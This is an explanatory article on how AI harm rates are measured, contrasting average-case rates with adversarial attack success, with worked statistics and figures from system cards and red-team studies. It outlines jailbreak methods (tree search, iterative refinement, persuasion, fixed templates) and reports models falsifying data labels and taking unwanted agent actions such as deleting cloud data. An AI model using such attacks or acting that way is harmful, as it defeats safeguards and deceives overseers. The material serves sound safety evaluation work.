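# Average-case and adversarial readings of AI harm thresholds

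## Two meanings of "the model will probably not cause harm"

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or commands to other software in reply to an input, usually a written request. A model that helps a student with chemistry homework may also be able to help someone make a poison gas, so developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. Some developers also set a harm threshold, a stated limit on harmful behaviour or risk that a model must meet before release or continued use. Nobody can promise that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a developer who claims that a model meets its threshold is usually claiming only that the model will probably not cause harm.

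People use "the model will probably not cause harm" to make two claims. On the average-case reading, harmful behaviour is rare over a stated distribution of inputs, such as a day of ordinary customer traffic. On the adversarial reading, an attacker with a stated level of skill, access and budget will probably fail to obtain harmful behaviour. A model that easily meets the average-case standard can still fall far short of the adversarial one.

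In commercial aviation, the design target for catastrophic failure is a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers this figure as an analogy and explicitly not as a target for AI, because AI safety lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. Another difference is that aircraft parts fail through wear and chance, while some language model users deliberately look for requests that make the model fail.

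### Capability, propensity and safeguards

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. Their example is a model that could teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, makes nearly the same distinction, defining capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

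There is some evidence that a model's general ability is a poor guide to its propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models behave when they have access to tools, compares each model's safety score with its rating on a popular scale of general language ability. The correlation was about 0.10, close to zero. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is either safer or more dangerous, and has to measure its propensities.

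A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, and the figure depends heavily on those conditions. Testers commonly collect prompts that might bring out a behaviour, run them all and report the share that did. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that this share is sensitive to the mix of situations in the test and can conflate a model's tendencies, abilities and refusal mechanisms.

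A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful output. One kind is refusal training, in which developers train a model to refuse, or decline to help with, harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that screen requests and replies, account monitoring, and bans. Refusal training typically lowers a model's propensity to give dangerous help but leaves much of the underlying capability in place, where an attacker may still be able to reach it. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

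MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, applies this distinction to two kinds of test in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). A safety evaluation gives the system a hazardous request, such as one about violent crime, in its original wording (the "seed prompt") and records whether the reply violates the standard. A jailbreak evaluation transforms the same request with an adversarial technique and records whether the system's behaviour gets worse.

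### Three rates

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that input $x$, which can be one request or a whole conversation, produces harmful behaviour from the model and its safeguards together. It is a probability because language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so a model might refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability. They found that it is below 1% but not zero for many queries, including some jailbreak attempts that had seemed not to work. Since $p(x)$ measures only harmful output, whether anyone comes to harm also depends on what happens after the reply.

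The average-case rate is the mean of $p(x)$ over an input distribution $D$, which is the mix of requests and situations that the model receives:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

The strict worst case is the largest value of $p(x)$ over the set $X$ of all inputs that the system allows:

$$R_{\max} = \max_{x \in X}\, p(x)$$

The practical adversarial rate is the chance that a given attacker $A$ succeeds at least once within a budget $b$ of attempts, time, money or expertise:

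$$R_{\text{adv}}(A, b) = \Pr[\,A \text{ obtains the harmful behaviour within } b\,]$$

All three closely resemble definitions used in work on image classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines an expected risk, a worst-case risk and a risk measured against one particular adversary. These definitions concern a classifier's error, but two of the paper's observations also apply directly to harmful text.

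A low expected risk is compatible with arbitrarily bad performance on any single input. If an input makes up one billionth of the traffic and produces harm every time, it adds one billionth to $R_{\text{avg}}$. If it never occurs in the traffic that the developer sampled, it adds nothing. In both cases, $R_{\max}$ is 1. An attacker who finds that input can use it every time, so a jailbreak can defeat an average-case assurance without showing that the average was wrong.

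Testers can estimate an average by drawing a sample, but to find a maximum they would have to search the whole input space, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the input. So they pick an attacker, run the attack and report the result. The true worst case is at least as bad as what that attacker found, and may be much worse. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. If the attack finds little harm, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and testers cannot tell which from the result alone.

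The strict worst case is a poor threshold for language models. The set of possible inputs has no practical limit, so nobody can show that $R_{\max}$ is small, while a single working jailbreak shows that it is large. One partial substitute is what Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk, the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ queries drawn from a distribution. It grows with the scale of use, but it covers only the sampled inputs, and an attacker can write others.

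That leaves $R_{\text{adv}}$, which testers can estimate if they specify the attacker and the attacker's resources. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate it as the share of attack trials that succeed within a fixed number of queries to the model. They also show that the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both score 100% with a limit of ten queries, but the second scores zero with a limit of nine. Because each extra try can add to the attacker's chance of success, $R_{\text{adv}}$ can even exceed $R_{\max}$, which describes a single input tried once.

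A model's adversarial rate also depends on the domain, even with attacker and budget fixed. The research organisation FAR.AI tests the safeguards of leading models against widely accessible jailbreaks, and its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that robustness varies substantially between providers and between domains. The first edition covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives as one domain and offensive hacking as another, so a figure for one should not be used for the other.

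### Ten million conversations a day

In this invented example, a chat service handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people who want help with something harmful. Assume the other conversations never produce harm, and each of the 100 comes from a different person with a single goal.

Suppose these 100 people simply ask. The model answers 0.2% of plain harmful requests, so the service gives 0.2 harmful answers a day, or one every five days. At ten million conversations a day, that is 0.02 per million conversations. Now suppose the same people persist, rewording their requests and trying published jailbreaks, and 60% of them succeed. The service then gives 60 harmful answers a day, or 6 per million conversations.

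| Invented case | Share of malicious users who succeed | Harmful answers per day | Rate over all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.2% | 0.2 | 2 per 100 million |
| Persistent attackers | 60% | 60 | 6 per million |
| No safeguards, every request answered | 100% | 100 | 10 per million |

In every row, any single conversation will probably not cause harm. Even when attackers are persistent, the developer could correctly say that 99.9994% of conversations end without a harmful answer, although each of those attackers will probably succeed.

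The bottom row is perhaps the most awkward for a threshold that counts conversations. Only one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, so the overall rate can never exceed one in 100,000, whatever the model does. A limit of one harmful answer per 50,000 conversations would look strict, but a model with no safeguards would meet it. The overall rate also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the service doubles its harmless traffic, the rate per conversation halves, while the 60 harmful answers a day and the 60% chance of success stay the same.

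The 0.2% is also an average, even though it concerns malicious people. It is taken over plain harmful requests instead of all traffic, and it is 100,000 times the rate per conversation for the same behaviour. An average-case figure has no meaning until its author names the input distribution. The success rate of a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts is likewise an average over that list. It matches the adversarial rate only for an attacker who would try those prompts and then give up.

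Sampling ordinary traffic would not reveal much here either. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from this service would contain 0.01 malicious ones on average, so about 99 samples in 100 would contain none. Jones and colleagues write that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

The average is still the right number when each harmful answer does modest damage and the damage adds up. A regulator should then care about the daily total, which is the average multiplied by the day's traffic. The adversarial rate matters most where one success could be catastrophic, because millions of harmless conversations would do little to offset the harm.

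### Two professional habits

The confusion arose because the two readings come from fields with different habits. Security engineers usually assume an opponent who chooses the input. They ask how hard a break would be as well as whether it is possible, and Ehghaghi and colleagues point to the classical measure, the "work factor", which is the computational effort an adversary must spend to breach a system. Machine-learning researchers usually report averages. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) traces this to an assumption behind almost all learning algorithms, that a model will receive inputs from the same distribution as its training data. The assumption works well enough for translation or the game of Go but fails when adversaries look for inputs that violate it. The textbook-style survey *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026)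 likewise places classical supervised learning on the average-case side and adversarial machine learning towards the worst-case end.

AI safety testing draws on both. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a proposal for protecting private data that AI agents handle, describes worst-case security analysis as a sharp departure from earlier work on model safety, which typically ran models on datasets of common adversarial queries. Working alone, Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found worst-case or adversarial reporting in four. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%, so the sample is weak evidence of how common the practice is, though it is probably not universal.

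### "Probably" as a frequency and as confidence

Even after a developer has chosen one of the two readings, "probably" remains ambiguous. It may refer to a frequency, meaning that fewer than half of attackers of this kind succeed, or to the assessor's confidence, based on the tests so far, that the safeguards hold. The frequency is a fact about the model and the people who use it, and further testing measures it better without changing it. The confidence depends on the assessor's evidence, so it can fall when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, even though the model has not changed.

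A careful claim needs both a frequency and a degree of confidence in it, as in "we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attackers succeed". The forecasts by Jones and colleagues show how evidence for the confidence might look. From 900 sampled queries, they predicted the worst-query risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The elicitation probabilities are frequencies, but the 86% is a track record, which gives an assessor some reason to trust the next forecast. That reason applies only under the study's conditions, in which test and deployment queries came from the same distribution and the simulated adversaries did not adapt to the model's replies.

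How much confidence testing can provide is disputed. Navaie argues that the inputs and outputs of a capable model are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can establish its probability of failure. This seems right for the strict worst case. It is a weaker objection to a claim about a specified attacker with a limited budget, because testers can at least try to refute that claim by acting as the attacker.

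The difference between frequency and confidence also changes what a bad outcome looks like. Suppose the invented service's assessors are 90% confident that no effective jailbreak exists, in which case 0.2% of malicious users succeed and the service gives one harmful answer every five days. They leave a 10% chance that one does exist and will spread, in which case 60% succeed and the service gives about 60 harmful answers a day until somebody finds the jailbreak and closes it. The expected number of harmful answers is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 60, or about 6 a day, but the service will see either far fewer or far more than that.

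## Measuring how often a model causes harm in ordinary use

The average-case rate $R_{\text{avg}}(D)$ is a mean, so testers can estimate it from a sample. They choose inputs, run the model on them with the safeguards that customers will have, and have a judge (a person or a model) decide whether each response is harmful. They then divide the number of harmful responses by the total number of responses and state how far chance could have moved the result. Published figures often depart from this procedure, sometimes for good reasons, and each departure changes what the rate means.

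### Choosing the inputs

The most direct method is to sample real traffic at random, because the sample has the mix of requests that an average-case claim is about. But this is wasteful, because so few of the sampled requests are harmful.

OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that are harder than ordinary ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, includes a set of "Production Benchmarks". The company based these on real user conversations but picked cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, because models were scoring too close to the maximum on its older tests. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18 and its test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users had reported as wrong.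 A model that fails 5% of such cases may fail far fewer than 5% of ordinary ones.

Another option is to test the model on plainly harmful requests. Anthropic does this in its single-turn tests, in which it grades the model's reply to a single request. For Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, Anthropic used requests that clearly violated its usage policy as well as benign requests on sensitive subjects. It included the benign ones to detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

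Testers also have to decide what counts as one test. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. If one of the assistant's twenty messages in a conversation is harmful, 5% of the messages have failed, but a tester who counts conversations would record the whole conversation as a failure.

### Running the model and grading its answers

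Customers use a model together with its safeguards, yet developers often test the model alone. OpenAI ran its Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, acting through software tools, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Rates from such tests will usually be higher than those customers see.

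Testing a model without the safeguards that users get by default can change the results a lot. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised transactions. Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%. When OpenAI added the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy therefore reduced the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from more than five to less than three.

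The judge makes mistakes too, and when harm is rare these can swamp the result. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge wrongly marks 1 harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. Out of a million answers it will report about 1,001 as harmful, of which one is real. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $e$ of harmless ones, the measured rate $q$ and the true rate $r$ are related by

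$$q = s\,r + e\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-e}{s-e}$$

Testers can in principle use this to correct the measured rate, but they would have to know $e$ extremely precisely. In the example, an error of 1 in 10,000 in $e$ is a hundred times larger than $r$. So somebody has to reread the flagged answers. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that every flag at that level has been a false positive, apart from synthetic tests meant to set it off.

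A judge can also apply a bad standard consistently. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card, the blogger thezvi noticed some slippage in the harmlessness scores. He suspected that much of the time the model was right and the rubric was wrong.

### Two averages that people confuse

The invented chat service had a traffic rate, measured over all conversations, and a 0.2% failure rate on plainly harmful requests. A developer that reports its model refused 99% of harmful requests has measured only the failure rate, in this case 1%.

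To convert one into the other, let $h$ be the share of traffic that is plainly harmful, $f$ the failure rate on those requests, and $g$ the rate of harmful answers to everything else:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = h f + (1-h)\,g$$

If $f$ is 1% and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the first term is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one harmful answer per million requests. The second term covers accidents, such as a wrong drug dose given to someone who asked in good faith. It applies to nearly all requests, so even a tiny $g$ matters. If $g$ is also one in a million, accidents double the total, and a refusal test would not detect any of them.

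The conversion is only as accurate as the estimate of $h$. A developer who knows only that harmful requests make up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of its traffic can conclude that the 1% failure rate adds between 0.1 and 10 harmful answers per million. Even after running a refusal test, the developer has to sample traffic to narrow that range.

Developers also publish how often their filters block requests, which is a different measure from these two averages. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That figure includes false alarms. If the filters blocked something in 5% of sessions and 1 session in 10,000 was harmful, at most 1 in 500 blocked sessions would be harmful.

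A fall in the block rate is just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early product testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the filters now raise fewer false alarms. But the block rate would also fall if the filters missed more of what they should block, so the rate alone can't show which happened.

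### When a test finds no failures

Testers who find no failures have not shown that the rate is zero. If each test fails with probability $r$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $r$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

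If a model causes no harm in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harm is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, but no lower. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

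The bound holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs with a prompt that described the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. In the baseline version, without that description, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, about eleven times the bound. The two results are consistent because changing the prompt changed the distribution.

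The rule also assumes independent tests. Suppose a set of 3,000 prompts consists of 100 requests in 30 wordings each. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the testers have effectively run 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. A judge that misses harm also raises the bound. If it catches 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

This arithmetic is a good reason to test on harmful requests directly. Suppose a developer wants to show that such requests produce fewer than one harmful answer per ten million requests of all kinds. It would need 30 million clean samples from random traffic, but only 3,000 from harmful requests if no more than 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, because 3,000 clean samples put $f$ below 0.1%. For the smaller test, the developer has to know $h$ and use test requests that resemble the harmful requests users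 really send.

### Reweighting from the test to the traffic

They often won't resemble them closely. Imagine a test set with 500 requests about weapons, of which the model fails one (0.2%), and 500 about illegal drugs, of which it fails 19 (3.8%). The overall failure rate is 2%. If 90% of the harmful requests in real traffic concern drugs, the rate that matters is 0.9 × 3.8% + 0.1 × 0.2%, or 3.44%. Statisticians call this reweighting. For a test distribution $D$ and a deployment distribution $D'$, the general form is

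$$R_{\text{avg}}(D') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\!\left[\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}\,p(x)\right]$$

Each result counts for more if its input is commoner in deployment than in the test, and for less if it is rarer.

Reweighting reduces precision when a few tests represent much of the traffic. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on test $i$. If ten tests out of 10,000 represent half of the real traffic, the effective sample size is about 40.

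Developers can use the same method to sample traffic more efficiently. In another invented case, a filter flags 5% of conversations as suspicious. Reviewers grade 5,000 flagged conversations and find ten harmful answers, a rate of 0.2%, which comes to 1 per 10,000 conversations overall. They also grade 5,000 unflagged conversations and find none. By the rule of three, the unflagged traffic could still have a rate of up to 0.06%, which would add 5.7 per 10,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged traffic, so the reviewers should grade more of it next.

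### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic's main figure for ordinary harmful requests is the harmless response rate on its single-turn tests. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had a slightly lower rate than Claude Opus 5, whose rate Anthropic had described as high. The drop came mainly from requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, differences that a single overall rate would hide.

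In an older card, Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests, plus or minus 0.29 points, in English only. If that margin is a 95% interval and the responses were independent, it corresponds to roughly 5,600 graded responses. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 97.84% for that model, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had by then added a category for illegal and controlled substances, so the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.1 figures are averages over different sets of requests. xAI's published refusal results for Grok 4.20 are also averages over harmful requests, not over traffic.

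OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests, including the Production Benchmarks. The closest OpenAI comes to measuring a rate in real traffic is a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the replies from software tools. A monitor then graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour in that turn from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

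Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, so by the rule of three, the rate of flags the monitor would grade at that level is below about 1 in 18,000. The severity cut-off affects the measured rate far more than the choice of model does. Astra had flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks, over 200 times its rate at severity 3 and above.

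| Published figure | What it averages over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, single-turn test | Plainly harmful requests, in English | 1.24% of responses not harmless |
| Claude Mythos Preview, single-turn test | Plainly harmful requests | 2.16% of responses not harmless |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex simulation | Past coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 0.063% flagged at severity 3 or above |
| Claude Fable 5, filter activity | User sessions | Under 5% with a block, harmful or not |

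The simulation is well designed but has some clear limits. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to tell a real trajectory from Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% for the reasoning in the original traffic. The method also covers only the last turn of a conversation shaped by other models, so it would miss problems that build up over many of Astra's own turns. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal risk, because its employees and customers use Codex differently.

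### What an average can support

These figures are most useful for comparing versions of a model. When both versions face the same tasks and judge, many of the errors in the inputs and grading affect them equally and partly cancel. OpenAI can therefore be fairly confident that Astra gets fewer serious flags than Sol on this kind of work, even if both rates are wrong as estimates of the rates in deployment. A developer still needs about 2,300 independent requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. It also needs to keep the test fixed, and OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

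An average is also a suitable measure of accidental harm, including small harms that add up over many users. Someone who asks about a medicine in good faith is not looking for the model's weak points, so a sample of past questions is a reasonable guide to future ones.

An average is much less informative about inputs that almost never appear in the distribution. A model could pass three thousand tests and still fail every time on a kind of request that makes up just under 1 in 1,000 of the traffic. At ten million conversations a day, that would be close to 10,000 failures daily. If a request never occurs in the sampled distribution, neither a larger sample nor reweighting helps, because $D(x)$ is zero and there is no result to reweight. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks came from employees who were presumably doing their jobs, so they provide almost no evidence of how Astra would respond to someone who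 had spent a week looking for a way past its safeguards.

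## Measuring how often a determined attacker succeeds

To learn how a model responds to someone who has spent a week looking for a way past its safeguards, testers have to play that person themselves, which is called red teaming. They choose a set of harmful goals, try to get the model to help with each one, and usually publish an "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this name is misleading, because the rate is normally the share of goals reached, however many attacks each goal took. They argue that many comparisons between such rates are unsound because the studies used the same name for different quantities.

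### Specifying the attacker

Testers have no existing traffic to sample in an adversarial test, so they have to invent the attacker $A$ and set the budget $b$ in $R_{\text{adv}}(A, b)$. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a precise definition of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, access and budget.

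Poorly chosen prompts can make an attack success rate misleading. One published evaluation used 160 prompts labelled as harmful, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found many that seemed harmless, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge subscribers. Of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Answering the two acceptable prompts still raises a model's attack success rate.

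The judge also has to identify successful attacks equally well in every model's replies. In another study, two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour unique to Claude 2.1 as harmful, which would make that model look easier to attack than it was.

The attacker's access matters at least as much. A member of the public may have only a chat window. A software developer can reach the model through a programming interface, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Someone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, controls the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarises two years of government testing, explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training from such models and that attackers can disable the other safeguards. The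 developer can't repair a weakness afterwards, because it no longer hosts the model. A success rate measured through a chat window is therefore very weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed against the same model once its weights are public.

Testers should also state what the attacker knows. An expert who has studied the safeguards is a different attacker from a novice who copies a jailbreak from a forum, even if each gets ten attempts.

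Testers need a rule for when to stop, which may be at the first success, after a fixed number of attempts, or when the money runs out. If they stop at the first success, they learn that the attacker can reach the goal but not whether the same jailbreak would work again. Someone also has to recognise a success. In automated tests, a scoring model often picks out the most harmful reply for the attacker. A novice with ten conflicting sets of instructions might not know which was right, so such a test can overstate what a novice would achieve.

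### Five ways to count success

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt success rate | How often does a single try work? | What happens when the attacker tries again |
| Success within k attempts | How many harmful goals can a persistent attacker reach? | Whether success came easily or on the last try |
| Success on every attempt | Can an attacker rely on the jailbreak each time? | Goals that the attacker needs to reach only once |
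| Number of universal jailbreaks found | Does one method work on many harmful requests? | How long the testers looked |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | How much skilled work does the first break take? | How little work it takes to reuse it |

The per-attempt rate is appropriate when attackers get only one try, perhaps because the provider bans an account after its first flagged request. Otherwise, success within k attempts is closer to what an attacker can achieve. One attack's per-attempt rate should never be compared with another's success within k attempts. In one published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the newer attack scored 89% and the older one 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the newer attack had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, while the older one had a single response. They compare this to judging two medical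 treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

They also tested how often an attacker could succeed through repetition alone. They gave a Llama 2 model each of the 160 prompts described above 50 times, with its randomness turned up and no jailbreak, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one reply judged harmful. In the earlier evaluation, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, with roughly 50 tries and a different judge. Both figures include the harmless prompts, so neither is a good measure of danger. But they suggest that much of an elaborate jailbreak's apparent success can come from the number of tries.

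Success on every attempt is a much stricter standard, and it matters to an attacker who wants to automate a jailbreak or sell it to others. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked on only five of ten consecutive attempts. When they counted a success only if a judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's rate dropped from 96% to 80%.

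That fall reflects how inconsistent the judge was. The ten verdicts came from repeated calls to the judge, and the fall disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues removed the judge's randomness. Testing whether a jailbreak is reliable requires ten fresh responses from the model, which they require in a separate procedure for selecting jailbreak prompts. Their experiments used small sets of prompts and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

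### Hours of expert work

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has found one doesn't have to search for a new jailbreak each time. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found at least one in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, its testers could extract forbidden information roughly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If every system has a universal jailbreak, its existence can't be used to distinguish well-defended systems from the rest, so the institute also reports how long its experts took to find one.

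Two of its tests, run six months apart, concerned biological misuse. Experts broke the first system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks performed similarly once experts had them working, so a success rate alone would not have shown the roughly fortyfold difference in the time needed.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the attacker wants and has access to. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute later tested the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos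 in cyber attack tests* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Expert hours are a useful measure because they help indicate who could mount the attack. Seven hours, one working day for a specialist, would stop a casual user but hardly slow a well-funded group, although a real attacker might also lose accounts to monitoring. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

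But the hours measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one, the next attacker may need only minutes, as the ten-minute test showed. Each published time also comes from one search by one team, so it can't show how much luck was involved.

### An automated attack on three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The lab develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that automated attacks find weaknesses. Franco discloses the connection and says that Anthropic neither authorised nor endorsed the work.

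The test used 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. The attacker was another language model that does not refuse harmful requests. It had no help from a human expert and received only the text that the target returned. Franco used four families of attack: tree search, which explores several versions of a request and pursues the promising ones; iterative refinement, which rewrites a request after each refusal; persuasion, which makes a single reworded request with no feedback; and fixed templates, which disguise every goal in the same few ways.

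| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

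The pooled figures in the bottom row are the fairest comparison, since all three models faced the same goals under the same two attack families. Franco's conclusion emphasises the total numbers of confirmed harmful completions, which are 1,315 for Opus 4.8, 620 for Fable 5, and 1,282 for Fable 5.1 on half as many attack families. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the models because Opus 4.8 faced almost 67,000 attempts, most of them fixed templates that nearly always failed, while Fable 5.1 faced 15,652. The success rates per attempt, 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, are no better, because the two models faced different mixes of attack.

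The pooled figures can understate how often a determined attacker succeeds, because they average the results of tree search and persuasion, and such an attacker would try both. A tree search attempt is a whole search for a way to reach one goal, so its rate is a success rate within a budget, while a persuasion attempt is one request. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker using both methods would reach at least 8.75% of the goals, if persuasion worked only where tree search did, and at most 16.4%, if the two never succeeded on the same goal. The pooled rate of 8.19% is below that range.

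Franco first used an automated scorer to flag suspicious replies. Five models from five companies then judged each flagged reply, and Franco counted it as a successful jailbreak if at least four of them called it harmful. The panel rejected many of the flags, including more than four-fifths of those from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful.

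The number of votes required affects the ranking as well as the rates. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 when four votes are required, but better when only one or two are. Requiring all five cuts the pooled rate to 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every setting, so that result is fairly secure. Franco read small samples of the replies and found no systematic over-counting, but nobody has checked the panel against human judges on a large sample.

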